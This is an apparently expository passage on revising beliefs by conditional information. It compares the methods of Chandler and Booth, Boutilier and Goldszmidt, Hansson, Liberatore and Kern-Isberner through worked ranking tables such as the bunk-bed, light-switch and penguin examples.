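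The same argument works for any plain news C. Let v be a world where C is true, and let A be the sentence that is true in v and in every world where C is false.

1. A ⊃ C is false exactly where C is false, so it is equivalent to C.
2. By assumption, an agent that learns C therefore comes to accept A ⇒ C, which means that C is true in all the most plausible A-worlds.
3. The only A-world in which C is true is v, so v is now more plausible than every world in which C is false.
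4. This holds for every C-world, and C1 and C2 preserve the old order among the C-worlds and among the others. The result is lexicographic revision.

So anyone who thinks lexicographic revision is sometimes the wrong response to plain news, as in the story of Alice and Bob, cannot treat learning a conditional as just learning the material conditional. Chandler and Booth also reject this treatment as a general rule. Their slogan for conditional revision is "revision by material conditionals plus".

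### Chandler and Booth's second step

Their own method starts from whatever operator the agent uses for plain sentences, and adds a further step:

1. Revise by A ⊃ B.
2. Make the smallest further change to the ordering that leads the agent to accept A ⇒ B, without changing the order among the worlds in which A ⊃ B is true.

The second step starts from the most plausible world in which A and B are both true. Any A-and-not-B worlds level with or above that world move to just below it, keeping their order among themselves. All other worlds stay where they were. With natural or restrained revision, the first step changes nothing for the inspector. The second step moves the cook to just below the gardener, which gives the order butler, driver, gardener, cook.

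By Theorem 1 of their paper, this is the unique closest ordering that meets both requirements, where closeness is the Kemeny distance from the ordering that results from the first step. To see why, let z be one of the most plausible worlds where A and B are both true, and let x be an A-and-not-B world that is level with z or above it. To accept A ⇒ B, the agent must rank some A-and-B world above x. Since z is at least as plausible as every other A-and-B world, and must remain so, z has to end up above x. So does every world that was at least as plausible as z and in which A ⊃ B is true. Any ordering that meets the requirements must include all these changes, and the method makes no others, so every alternative is further away.

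The agent ends up with the same plain beliefs as if it had learned A ⊃ B. After the first step, A ⊃ B is true in all the most plausible worlds. The second step moves down only worlds where A ⊃ B is false, so the most plausible worlds stay the same. Learning A ⇒ B therefore differs from learning A ⊃ B only in its effect on conditional beliefs.

An agent in state N, for example, believes the animal is a red bird but has no view about its colour if it is not a bird. Suppose the agent learns "if it is not a bird, it is red". The agent already believes the corresponding material conditional, so natural revision by that material conditional would leave the agent in state N. The second step breaks the tie between the two non-bird worlds and takes the agent to state R without changing its plain beliefs.

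If the first step already leads the agent to accept A ⇒ B, the second changes nothing. If A is a logical truth, learning A ⇒ B is the same as learning B, so the method agrees with ordinary revision on plain news. Chandler and Booth also show that when the agent uses natural, restrained or lexicographic revision for the first step, the new order of the A-worlds is the one the agent would get by setting aside the worlds where A is false and revising the rest by B.

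The only worlds that become less plausible relative to others under the method are those in which A is true and B is false. Kern-Isberner's earlier postulates for conditional revision, the subject of the next section, do not guarantee this, and Chandler and Booth defend it with an example. Someone is visiting their home town and doubts that either of two old friends, Alex and Ben, will be there. If they heard that one of the two was coming, they would still not expect the other, and if they heard that exactly one was coming, they could not say which. Then they learn that if Alex is in town, Ben will be too. This should certainly not make Alex the more likely of the two to come alone. Under Chandler and Booth's method, the most plausible possibility is still that neither comes, followed by Ben alone, then both, then Alex alone. If the visitor then hears that exactly one friend is in town,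 they conclude that it is Ben.

### The bunk beds

Another of their examples supports the requirement that the order among worlds where A ⊃ B is true should not change. Two children, Akira and Bashir, have spent the night in a room with bunk beds. In the morning both beds are unmade, so Akira's parent believes that the children slept in different beds, but does not know who slept where. If they had shared a bed, the parent would have no view about which one. The parent then learns that if Akira slept on top, Bashir did too, because Bashir does not like people sleeping above him.

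The parent should still believe that the children slept in different beds, and should now conclude that Akira slept on the bottom and Bashir on top. The parent has no reason to form a view about which bed they chose if they shared one after all.

Let A be "Akira slept on top" and B be "Bashir slept on top". The next table shows the ordering at each step of Chandler and Booth's method, with natural revision as the first step, and of Boutilier and Goldszmidt's 1993 method. The numbers give only each world's position in the ordering.

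| World | Before | After A ⊃ B, natural | Then securing A ⇒ B | Boutilier and Goldszmidt: contract | Then expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira top, Bashir bottom | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Akira bottom, Bashir top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both top | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both bottom | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Natural revision by A ⊃ B makes "Akira bottom, Bashir top" the most plausible world, so the parent now has the right plain beliefs. But "Akira top, Bashir bottom" is still more plausible than "both top", so if the parent learned that Akira slept on top, they would conclude that Bashir slept on the bottom. The second step corrects this by moving "Akira top, Bashir bottom" below "both top". The two worlds in which the children shared a bed are still tied, as they should be.

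The result is the same for any revision operator that satisfies C1, including natural revision. C1 keeps the old order of the three worlds in which A ⊃ B is true, and the fourth world must rank below "both top" for the parent to accept the conditional.

Boutilier and Goldszmidt first contract, which here means giving up the opposite conditional A ⇒ not-B. They do this by raising the most plausible A-and-B worlds to the level of the most plausible A-and-not-B worlds. They then expand by A ⇒ B, which moves those A-and-not-B worlds to just below that level. In the bunk-bed case, contraction puts "both top" level with the two worlds in which the children slept apart. Expansion then lowers "Akira top, Bashir bottom", leaving "Akira bottom, Bashir top" and "both top" tied as the most plausible worlds.

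The parent now believes that Bashir slept on top but no longer believes that the children slept in different beds, even though the unmade beds are still just as good evidence that they did. The parent has also acquired an unwarranted conditional belief and, on learning that the children had shared a bed, would now conclude that it was the top one.

The two methods give the same result if the agent did not previously accept A ⇒ not-B and Chandler and Booth's method uses natural revision as its first step. In that case there is nothing to contract, and both methods just lower the A-and-not-B worlds that were level with the best A-and-B worlds. Chandler and Booth prove that this result is the rational closure of the agent's old conditional beliefs together with the new one. As with plain beliefs, the difficult cases arise when the new information contradicts something the agent already accepts.

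### The light switch

When the news does contradict an earlier conditional belief, Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method has a more general problem. If the agent believed A before learning A ⇒ B, it always ends up believing both A and B. Unless B was already compatible with the agent's beliefs, the top worlds were all A-and-not-B worlds. Contraction brings the best A-and-B worlds up to join them, and expansion then removes the A-and-not-B worlds, leaving only A-and-B worlds at the top.

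The agent can therefore never respond by giving up A. This rules out modus tollens, the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Chandler and Booth object with an example. Someone sees that a light switch is down and concludes that the light in the bathroom next door is on. The owner then says that, contrary to what one might expect, when the bathroom light is on, the switch is up. The sensible conclusion is that the light is off.

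The following ranks are for someone who is surer that the switch is down than that the light is on.

| World | Before | Chandler and Booth | Boutilier and Goldszmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| light on, switch down | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| light off, switch down | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| light off, switch up | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| light on, switch up | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If Chandler and Booth's method uses natural revision as its first step, the person concludes that the light is off and the switch is down, which was the least plausible of the four possibilities before the owner spoke. Under Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method, the person comes to believe that the switch is up, although they can see that it is down.

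Modus tollens is not always the right response. Someone who has seen that the light is on but is only guessing about the switch should keep the belief about the light and change the one about the switch. Chandler and Booth's method allows this too, because the prior ordering determines which belief is given up. The first step selects the most plausible world in which the owner's sentence is true, and for this person that would be the one in which the light is on and the switch is up.

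### Hansson's distance method

In 1992, Hansson proposed that an agent who learns a conditional should move to the closest state in which it accepts that conditional. If several states are equally close, it should accept only the conditionals that all of them support. This seems to apply the principle of minimal change directly to conditional beliefs, without using the material conditional.

To assess Hansson's method, Chandler and Booth take an epistemic state to be a plausibility ordering and measure the distance between orderings by the Kemeny distance. On this reading, learning a plain sentence is the same as natural revision, so Hansson's method has the same problem with the red bird.

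The method also gives a questionable answer in the bunk-bed case. The closest ordering that supports the new conditional is "Akira bottom, Bashir top", then "both top", then "Akira top, Bashir bottom", then "both bottom". The parent still believes that the children slept in different beds, but on learning that they had shared one, would now conclude that it was the top one. This conditional belief is unwarranted, yet the ordering is at a distance of 4 from the original, while Chandler and Booth's result and Boutilier and Goldszmidt's are both at a distance of 5. Closeness to the original therefore favours the wrong ordering over both results and doesn't decide between them. This is why Chandler and Booth need the extra requirement about the worlds in which A ⊃ B is true.

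Their strongest objection is that Hansson's method violates one of the AGM postulates, Conjunction 2. The inspector's case shows how. Two orderings that rank the gardener above the cook are equally close to the old one:

- butler, driver, gardener, cook, which lowers the cook;
- butler, gardener, cook, driver, which raises the gardener.

Chandler and Booth's method gives the first, and Boutilier and Goldszmidt's gives the second. Under Hansson's method the inspector accepts only what both orderings support. On learning that it was not the butler, the inspector would suspect the driver under one ordering and the gardener under the other, and so would believe only that it was one of these two. This is compatible with "it was the cook or the driver", and adding that sentence leaves only the driver. By Conjunction 2, an inspector who learned both things at once should therefore believe that it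 was the driver. But learning both is the same as learning "it was the cook or the driver", since that already rules out the butler. One ordering then supports the driver and the other supports the cook, so the inspector has no view on which of them it was.

Chandler and Booth grant that whether the proposal works depends on how one represents epistemic states and measures distance. They also mention that merging the closest orderings into one, instead of keeping only what they have in common, might repair it. As Liberatore points out, Hansson's own version does not use orderings. It represents an agent by a set of sentences that need not contain all its logical consequences, so Abe and Bob would be in different states. The objection about Conjunction 2 applies to the version with orderings.

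### Learning something only under current conditions

Conditional news also helps explain when natural revision gives the right answer. Liberatore tells the story of Bruno, whose cat escapes from its cage at a railway station. Bruno believes the cat is outside, goes out to look for it, and hears meowing from under a parked pickup truck. Then a station employee phones to say that the cat is in one of the station rooms. Bruno should now believe that the cat is not outside, but still believe that he heard meowing.

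In another version of the story, Bruno hears nothing, but he sees something that moves like a cat under the truck and concludes that it is a cat. After the phone call, he should no longer be sure, since a cat seemed likely only because his own was out there.

In both stories, as with the red bird and the thermometer, the agent learns x, then y, then not-x. Natural revision leaves Bruno with no view about y in either story, which is right for the shape under the truck but wrong for the meowing.

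Liberatore explains that natural revision turns plain news into conditional news. Suppose the worlds where x is true are tied at the top and the worlds where x is false are tied below them. Revising naturally by y then gives the same ordering as revising naturally by x ⇒ y. In both cases, the worlds where x and y are both true go to the top, followed by the worlds where x is true and y is false, and then the worlds where x is false, which remain tied. So when Bruno hears meowing, natural revision makes him believe only that if his cat is outside, there is meowing.

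Liberatore states this generally by defining another operation, uncontingent revision. Revising this way by A ⇒ B makes every world in which A and B are true more plausible than every world in which A is true and B is false, with as little other change as possible. Natural revision by a plain sentence B is the same as uncontingent revision by Q ⇒ B, where Q is true in exactly those worlds that are at least as plausible as the most plausible B-world. Q is therefore the condition under which the agent believes B.

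If B is compatible with what the agent believes, Q is the conjunction of its current beliefs. If B contradicts them, Q also includes less plausible worlds, down to the first level at which B is possible. When the inspector first learned that the culprit lived elsewhere, the most plausible world where this was true had the driver as the culprit, so Q was "it was the butler, the cook or the driver". Under natural revision, the inspector learned only that if it was one of these three, it was the driver. The news did not change the gardener's position, and when the inspector later heard that the driver was innocent, the butler was again the main suspect.

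An agent that can learn conditionals can use uncontingent revision for both the red bird and the thermometer. It revises by "the animal is red" in the first case and by "if the thermometer works, it is freezing" in the second. For plain news, uncontingent revision is the same as lexicographic revision, so the agent still believes that the animal is red after the expert's report. When the agent learns that the thermometer is broken, it has no view about the temperature, because the conditional it learned was only about worlds in which the thermometer works.

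One drawback is that someone has to decide which conditional the agent has learned. What Bruno sees and hears does not come as a sentence that already states the condition. Uncontingent revision also has the weakness of lexicographic revision that Alice's case illustrates, since the two are the same for plain news.

*On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) considers an agent that learns something richer than a conditional, a complete plausibility ordering, and uses it to revise its own. Every strict ranking in the new ordering must also hold in the result, and if the new ordering ranks all worlds equally, the agent keeps its old strict rankings. The paper's postulates allow exactly one way to do this. A conditional leaves much more open, because an agent that learns A ⇒ B is told only that some A-and-B world should be more plausible than every A-and-not-B world,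 and it must decide which worlds to move.

### Where do the worlds in which A is false belong?

Liberatore shows that requiring minimal change does not settle how to revise by a conditional A ⇒ B. A natural version of conditional revision lowers the A-and-not-B worlds to just below the best A-and-B world, as Chandler and Booth's method does if its first step is natural revision. An alternative raises the best A-and-B worlds to just above the best A-and-not-B worlds and leaves everything else in place. Both are minimal in the sense that making only some of the same changes to the old ordering's comparisons would not produce an ordering that supports A ⇒ B.

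The two methods differ in where they rank the worlds in which A is false. Lowering the A-and-not-B worlds preserves the order between not-A worlds and A-and-B worlds, while raising the best A-and-B worlds preserves the order between not-A worlds and A-and-not-B worlds. In the bunk-bed case, raising the best A-and-B worlds puts "both top" above everything else, so the parent would conclude that the children had shared the top bunk.

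That is a good reason to lower worlds instead of raising them in this case, but Liberatore doubts that it justifies a general rule. The conditional A ⇒ B supports the worlds where A and B are both true and is irrelevant to those where A is false. Chandler and Booth's requirement preserves the order between these two kinds of world because A ⊃ B is true in both. In Liberatore's view, this treats irrelevance as support, even though the difference between them is the reason to distinguish A ⇒ B from A ⊃ B.

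Liberatore's own justification for lowering worlds is a principle of naivety, by which every world should stay as plausible as the news allows. Learning what holds if A is true does not count against any world in which A is false, so none of those worlds should become less plausible relative to the A-and-B worlds. Among the revisions that change the ordering minimally and keep the order within each of the three groups of worlds (A-and-B, A-and-not-B, and not-A), only the natural version is as naive as possible.

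Naivety can look foolish, as when a treasure hunter who starts with no opinions learns, one after another, that bankruptcy is certain unless Santa Claus exists, unless there is a pot of gold at the end of the rainbow, and unless the Holy Grail is real. The world in which all three exist and the treasure hunter stays solvent is still among the most plausible, because nothing learned contradicts it. Liberatore takes this as a sign that the principle suits only some situations, and says that natural revision already behaves this way.

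An agent who learns "if A, then B" can lower the A-and-not-B worlds or raise the best A-and-B worlds. Either way, the order stays the same among the worlds where A and B are true, among those where A is true and B is false, and among those where A is false. Kern-Isberner had already made this a postulate in 1999.

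## What does it mean to preserve the structure of conditional beliefs?

*A thorough axiomatization of a principle of conditional preservation in belief revision* (Kern-Isberner 2003) builds a theory on the idea that learning A ⇒ B should not change the order within any of the three groups into which it divides the worlds. Boutilier wanted an agent to keep as many conditional beliefs as it can, whereas Kern-Isberner requires every change in plausibility to come from the conditionals being learned. If these do not distinguish between two worlds, the agent has no reason to move one relative to the other. It may lose old conditional beliefs and gain others, provided that the learned conditionals account for each change.

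### How conditionals sort worlds

The division of worlds into three groups goes back to the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti. Worlds in which A and B are both true confirm A ⇒ B, and worlds in which A is true and B is false refute it. The conditional does not apply to worlds in which A is false.

Logicians usually use this classification to check a conditional against a given world, but Kern-Isberner also uses it to describe learning. To accept A ⇒ B, an agent must rank some confirming world above every refuting one, so it may have to raise confirming worlds or lower refuting ones. The conditional doesn't distinguish among confirming worlds or among refuting worlds, so the worlds in each group should move together.

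When an agent learns several conditionals at once, each one divides the possible worlds differently. Suppose someone waiting for a train learns "if there is a strike, the train will be late" (a ⇒ c) and "if there is snow, the train will be late" (b ⇒ c).

| World | a ⇒ c | b ⇒ c | Conditional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| strike, snow, late | confirms | confirms | x⁺y⁺ |
| strike, snow, on time | refutes | refutes | x⁻y⁻ |
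| strike, no snow, late | confirms | does not apply | x⁺ |
| strike, no snow, on time | refutes | does not apply | x⁻ |
| no strike, snow, late | does not apply | confirms | y⁺ |
| no strike, snow, on time | does not apply | refutes | y⁻ |
| no strike, no snow, late | does not apply | does not apply | 1 |
| no strike, no snow, on time | does not apply | does not apply | 1 |

The last column gives what *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* calls the conditional structure of each world. The symbol x⁺ means that the world confirms the conditional about strikes, and x⁻ means that the world refutes it. The symbols y⁺ and y⁻ do the same for the conditional about snow, and 1 means that neither conditional applies. The symbols multiply and cancel like factors in a fraction, so dividing the structure of the first world, x⁺y⁺, by that of the fifth, y⁺, leaves x⁺, the effect of the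 conditional about strikes alone. The order of the factors doesn't matter, because the agent learns both conditionals together and neither has priority.

### Indifference and preservation

We can also use the notation to compare collections of worlds. One pair might consist of the world with both strike and snow and the world with neither, and another of the world with only a strike and the world with only snow, with the train on time in all four. The four worlds all have different structures, but each pair contains exactly one refutation of each conditional and no confirmations, so the pairs are alike with respect to the two conditionals.

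Two collections of worlds match if they have the same size and, for each conditional in a given set, contain the same number of worlds that confirm it and the same number that refute it. *A Conditional Perspective of Belief Revision* (Sezgin, 2023) uses this kind of counting in place of the algebra. A ranking function satisfies conditional indifference with respect to the set if matching collections always have the same total rank. In particular, two worlds with the same conditional structure must have the same rank.

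A collection may count a world more than once. If a signal failure would also make the train late, there are three worlds in which exactly two of the three causes occur and the train is late. Together they confirm each of the three conditionals twice. A matching collection counts the late world with all three causes twice and adds a late world with none, which confirms no conditional but makes the two collections the same size. Size matters because an agent often has to add a constant to all ranks to bring the lowest back to 0, and the total for a larger collection would include that constant more times.

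An agent's old ranking function need not be indifferent with respect to what the agent learns, since the agent may have many other reasons for ranking worlds as it does. The principle of conditional preservation therefore constrains only the change in ranks, requiring that *matching collections change their total rank by the same amount*. Suppose that, relative to the world with neither strike nor snow, the agent lowers "strike only, on time" and "snow only, on time" by 1 rank each. It must then lower "strike and snow, on time" by 2.

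*Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* contains a theorem that turns the principle into a recipe. A revision of κ by a finite set of conditionals satisfies the principle if and only if there are numbers κ₀, κᵢ⁺ and κᵢ⁻ such that, for every world w,

κ\*(w) = κ(w) + κ₀ + (the sum of κᵢ⁺ over the new conditionals that w confirms) + (the sum of κᵢ⁻ over the new conditionals that w refutes).

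A world's new rank is its old rank, plus a constant that is the same for all worlds, plus a fixed amount for each new conditional the world confirms and another for each one it refutes.

Every revision of this form satisfies the principle, because the total change for a collection depends only on its size and its numbers of confirmations and refutations, which are the same for matching collections. For the converse, suppose the agent learns only one conditional. Single worlds in the same group match, so the principle requires their ranks to change by the same amount. For worlds to which the conditional does not apply, this amount is κ₀. For worlds that confirm or refute it, the amount is κ₀ + κ⁺ or κ₀ + κ⁻, respectively. With several conditionals, the proof reduces to solving a system of linear equations.

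### Adding success

The principle does not require an agent to accept what it learns. An agent that changes nothing satisfies it, with all the numbers set to 0. A c-revision is a revision that satisfies the principle and makes the agent accept all the new conditionals.

For a single conditional A ⇒ B, this gives a simple inequality. After the revision, the best confirming world has rank κ(A and B) + κ₀ + κ⁺, and the best refuting world has rank κ(A and not-B) + κ₀ + κ⁻. The agent accepts A ⇒ B if the confirming world has the lower rank, which means that

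κ⁻ − κ⁺ > κ(A and B) − κ(A and not-B).

Only the difference between κ⁻ and κ⁺ matters here, so the agent can reward confirming worlds, penalise refuting ones, or do some of each. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* recommends penalties as a rule of thumb. With κ⁺ = 0, the only number left to choose is a penalty η ≥ 0 for the refuting worlds, and

η > κ(A and B) − κ(A and not-B).

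The constant κ₀ then restores the lowest rank to 0. Every refuting world ends up less plausible than the most plausible confirming world. The most plausible world is therefore always one in which A ⊃ B is true, so κ₀ = −κ(A ⊃ B).

The bunk bed case illustrates this and shows why the preference for penalties matters. The parent thinks the children slept in different beds, then learns that if Akira slept on top, Bashir did too.

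| World | The new conditional | Before | Penalty of 2 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira top, Bashir bottom | refuted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Akira bottom, Bashir top | does not apply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both top | confirmed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both bottom | does not apply | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty has to be greater than 1 − 0, so the smallest whole number it can be is 2. This gives the same order as Chandler and Booth's method, as does any larger penalty. In the light switch case, the smallest penalty is 4, and the order again matches theirs.

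The last column shows what happens if the parent instead rewards the confirming world, lowering its rank from 1 to −1. Adding 1 to every rank brings that world back to 0, which leads to the unwanted conclusion that the children shared the top bunk. But this revision also satisfies the principle of conditional preservation, and the parent accepts the new conditional, so ruling it out also requires a preference for penalties. Liberatore's principle of naivety is one reason for that preference.

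### Plain news

A plain sentence A is the same as the conditional ⊤ ⇒ A, whose antecedent is a logical truth. This conditional applies to every world. Worlds in which A is true confirm it, and the others refute it. The new ranks are therefore

κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w,

κ(w) − κ(A) + η, if A is false in w,

where η is greater than κ(A) − κ(not-A). Darwiche and Pearl's operator is a special case with η = κ(A) + 1, as Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues, in *Strategic Principles for Revising Ranking Functions*, point out. So is Jin and Thielscher's reinforcement revision. If the agent does not already believe A, Darwiche and Pearl's penalty is also the smallest possible. If it does, the smallest penalty is 0 and nothing changes, which is how their operator worked in its 1994 version.

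The principle also explains what natural revision gets wrong in the story of the red bird. Learning "red" makes the red bird more plausible than the non-red bird, so the red non-bird should gain the same advantage over the non-red non-bird, but natural revision leaves those two tied. No choice of ranks makes the resulting order satisfy the principle. Under any c-revision, the agent still believes that the animal is red after the expert's report.

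### Comparison with Chandler and Booth

Sezgin describes Chandler and Booth's method, which begins with the material conditional, as working from the bottom up and c-revision as working from the top down, because a c-revision handles the conditional directly and treats the material conditional as a special case. Learning A ⊃ B is learning ⊤ ⇒ (A ⊃ B), and the worlds that refute this are exactly those that refute A ⇒ B. An agent therefore penalises the same worlds in both cases, but the penalty for A ⊃ B only has to satisfy

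η > κ(A ⊃ B) − κ(A and not-B).

Since κ(A ⊃ B) is never greater than κ(A and B), a penalty large enough for A ⇒ B is always large enough for A ⊃ B, but not the other way round. In the bunk-bed case, a penalty of 1 is enough to make the parent believe the material conditional. "Akira top, Bashir bottom" would then tie with "both top", so a parent who later learned that Akira slept on top would have no belief about where Bashir slept. The parent needs a penalty of 2 to accept the conditional. In this framework, the "plus" in Chandler and Booth's slogan "revision by material conditionals plus" is a larger penalty.

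Chandler and Booth's method works on plausibility orderings, which have no numbers. To compare it with c-revision, Sezgin numbers the levels of an ordering from 0 up, applies the c-revision with the smallest penalty, and then discards the numbers. The result meets the main conditions that Chandler and Booth place on their operator.

Sezgin gives an example where the two methods still disagree. An agent learns a ⇒ b in a language that also has a third basic sentence, c. Chandler and Booth's method starts with restrained revision, and the numbers in their column show only each world's position in the ordering. The smallest possible penalty for the c-revision is 4.

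| World | The new conditional | Before | Chandler and Booth | c-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| a, b, not-c | confirmed | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| a, not-b, c | refuted | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| a, not-b, not-c | refuted | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| not-a, b, c | does not apply | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| not-a, b, not-c | does not apply | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| not-a, not-b, c | does not apply | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| not-a, not-b, not-c | does not apply | 1 | 0 | 0 |

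The orders differ only in the position of the world that was originally most plausible, "a, not-b, not-c". Chandler and Booth move it to a new level of its own, just below the best confirming world. The c-revision moves it by a fixed distance, to a level that already contains two worlds.

This tie depends on how one numbers the levels. If the three worlds at rank 4 had been at rank 5, the old ordering would have been the same, but "a, not-b, not-c" would have ended up above the other two, as it does under Chandler and Booth's method. This is appropriate if the agent's ranks are meaningful, because a larger gap then means a larger difference in plausibility. If the agent starts with only an ordering, equal gaps are a convention, and its conditional beliefs after the revision can depend on that convention.

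### Penguins

Chandler and Booth's method handles one conditional at a time, while a c-revision can handle a whole set at once. Research on default reasoning studies conclusions that normally hold but allow exceptions. Its standard example has three conditionals that no penguin can satisfy together: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly.

Suppose that an agent with no opinions, whose worlds all have rank 0, learns these conditionals together. How large each penalty must be then depends on the others. For each conditional, one finds the smallest total of other penalties incurred by any world that confirms it, and the smallest incurred by any world that refutes it. The penalty for that conditional must be greater than the first total minus the second.

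1. **Birds fly.** A flying bird that is not a penguin refutes none of the three conditionals. A bird that neither flies nor is a penguin refutes only this one. Both totals are 0, so the penalty must be greater than 0.
2. **Penguins are birds.** A penguin that is a bird refutes "penguins do not fly" if it flies and "birds fly" if it doesn't. A penguin that is not a bird and does not fly refutes neither. The penalty must therefore be greater than the smaller of the other two.
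3. **Penguins do not fly.** A penguin that does not fly refutes "birds fly" if it is a bird and "penguins are birds" if it isn't. A flying penguin that is a bird refutes neither. Again, the penalty must be greater than the smaller of the other two.

The smallest whole numbers that meet these conditions are 1, 2 and 2. The rank of each world is the sum of the penalties it incurs.

| World | Refuted conditionals | Sum (c-revision) | Maximum (system Z) |
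|---|---|---|---|
| not a penguin, bird, flies | none | 0 | 0 |
| not a penguin, bird, does not fly | birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| not a penguin, not a bird | none | 0 | 0 |
| penguin, bird, does not fly | birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| penguin, bird, flies | penguins do not fly | 2 | 2 |
| penguin, not a bird, does not fly | penguins are birds | 2 | 2 |
| penguin, not a bird, flies | both conditionals about penguins | 4 | 2 |

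The agent expects a bird to fly, and expects a penguin to be a bird that does not fly. Nobody had to tell it that conditionals about penguins take priority over those about birds in general, because the larger penalties for the penguin conditionals follow from the inequalities.

An agent may also learn about the exception later. In an example from Sezgin, the agent accepts "birds fly" to degree 1 and "penguins are birds" to degree 2, so it expects penguins to fly. It then learns that they don't. The best world confirming this has rank 1 and the best world refuting it has rank 0, so the smallest penalty is 2. The new ranks match the column of sums. The agent has given up "penguins fly" but still accepts "birds fly" and "penguins are birds".

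The news could have made the agent doubt that penguins are birds if the agent had believed this less firmly. If it had accepted "penguins are birds" only to degree 1, then after the revision "penguin, bird, does not fly" and "penguin, not a bird, does not fly" would both have had rank 1, and the agent would have had no view on whether penguins are birds. The principle preserves relations between ranks, and an old conditional belief survives if those relations still support it.

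### Why add the penalties?

The last column of the table gives the ranks under system Z, a method that Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl developed for turning a set of conditionals into a ranking function. It yields the same ordering as rational closure. In this example it uses the same penalties (1, 2 and 2), but a world that refutes several conditionals gets only the largest of their penalties.

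The difference matters if the agent also learns that birds have wings, with a penalty of 1. A penguin that is a bird, has wings and does not fly is a counterexample only to "birds fly", while the same penguin without wings is also a counterexample to "birds have wings". In system Z both penguins have rank 1, so the agent has no view on whether penguins have wings, although its only unusual belief about penguins is that they don't fly. Adding the penalties gives ranks 1 and 2, so the agent expects penguins to have wings.

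System Z violates conditional indifference here. Compare two pairs of worlds, in all of which the animal is a bird:

- a wingless penguin that does not fly, and a flying bird with wings that is not a penguin;
- a winged penguin that does not fly, and a flying bird without wings that is not a penguin.

The two pairs match because each contains the same number of confirmations and refutations of each of the four conditionals. Adding up the penalties gives each pair a total rank of 2, whereas in system Z the totals are 1 and 2.

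Because penalties add up, it also matters whether an agent learns two things separately or as a single conditional. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* takes an example from Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Pearl. An agent learns that Swedes are tall and that Swedes are fair-haired, each with a penalty of 1. A short, fair-haired Swede has rank 1 and a short, dark-haired one has rank 2, so the agent still expects a short Swede to be fair-haired. If the agent instead learns the single conditional "Swedes are tall and fair-haired", both kinds of short Swede incur the same penalty, so the agent has no view about a short Swede's hair colour.

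Kern-Isberner uses the same distinction to answer the objection to C2 about the adder and the multiplier. A set of sentences can show whether an agent has learned one piece of information or two, which a single plain sentence cannot. An agent with no opinions that learns the set {the adder works, the multiplier works}, with a penalty of 1 for each sentence, ends up with the same ranks as after two separate reports. If it then learns that the adder is broken, it still believes that the multiplier works. C2 still holds whenever the agent learns a single plain sentence, including the conjunction of these two.

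### The postulates of 1999

A few years earlier, Kern-Isberner (1999) approached the problem without numbers in *Postulates for Conditional Belief Revision*, for agents that learn one conditional at a time. The postulates use two relations between conditionals.

C ⇒ D is a *subconditional* of A ⇒ B if every world that confirms C ⇒ D also confirms A ⇒ B, and every world that refutes C ⇒ D also refutes A ⇒ B. Typically, C adds a condition to A. For example, "if it is a small bird, it flies" is a subconditional of "if it is a bird, it flies".

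C ⇒ D is *perpendicular* to A ⇒ B if all the worlds to which C ⇒ D applies fall into the same one of A ⇒ B's three groups. "If it is a bird that flies, it sings" is perpendicular to "if it is a bird, it flies", because it applies only to flying birds, all of which confirm the second conditional. The relation is not symmetric, because "if it is a bird, it flies" applies to all birds, and the conditional about singing puts birds that don't fly in a different group from flying birds that don't sing.

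Kern-Isberner assumes that the agent learns a conditional that some world confirms, and that the result is again an epistemic state.

- **CR1.** After learning A ⇒ B, the agent accepts A ⇒ B.
- **CR2.** Learning A ⇒ B leaves the epistemic state unchanged exactly when the agent already accepted A ⇒ B.
- **CR3.** Learning ⊤ ⇒ B is an AGM revision by B.
- **CR4.** Conditionals that the same worlds confirm and the same worlds refute have the same effect.
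- **CR5.** If C ⇒ D is perpendicular to A ⇒ B, the agent accepts C ⇒ D after learning A ⇒ B exactly when it did so before.
- **CR6.** If C ⇒ D is a subconditional of A ⇒ B and the agent accepts it, the agent still accepts it after learning A ⇒ B.
- **CR7.** If C ⇒ D is a subconditional of A ⇒ not-B and the agent accepts it after learning A ⇒ B, the agent already accepted it before.

CR5, CR6 and CR7 deal with preservation. CR5 requires the order within each of the three groups to stay the same. CR6 and CR7 together mean that no confirming world falls in the order relative to a refuting one. As with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, one can check this by taking a C that is true in only two worlds. A c-revision that uses penalties satisfies all three, because it shifts each group as a block and can only lower the refuting worlds relative to the others.

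The Darwiche-Pearl postulates follow when the antecedent is empty, that is, when the agent learns ⊤ ⇒ A.

- **C1 and C2 follow from CR5.** C ⇒ D is perpendicular to ⊤ ⇒ A if C entails A or C entails not-A. In both cases the agent must accept C ⇒ D after learning A exactly when it did so before.
- **C3 follows from CR6.** C ⇒ A is a subconditional of ⊤ ⇒ A, because the worlds that confirm it are A-worlds and the worlds that refute it are not. So if the agent accepts C ⇒ A, learning A does not change this.
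- **C4 follows from CR7.** C ⇒ not-A is a subconditional of ⊤ ⇒ not-A. So if the agent accepts C ⇒ not-A after learning A, it did so before.

The four seemingly separate rules for plain news thus follow from one idea about conditionals. The postulates share the main weakness of the originals in leaving open how far the groups move relative to one another. In particular, they do not determine how worlds to which the new conditional does not apply should move relative to the rest. For example, a parent who rewards "both top" in the bunk-bed case violates none of CR5 to CR7.

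*Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* adds an eighth postulate, which goes beyond preservation:

**CR8.** If C ⇒ D is a subconditional of A ⇒ B and the agent does not accept C ⇒ not-D, then it accepts C ⇒ D after learning A ⇒ B.

An agent that learns "birds fly" should also accept "small birds fly", unless it already believed that small birds don't. When the antecedent is empty, CR8 becomes the Independence postulate that Booth and Meyer, and Jin and Thielscher, later proposed.

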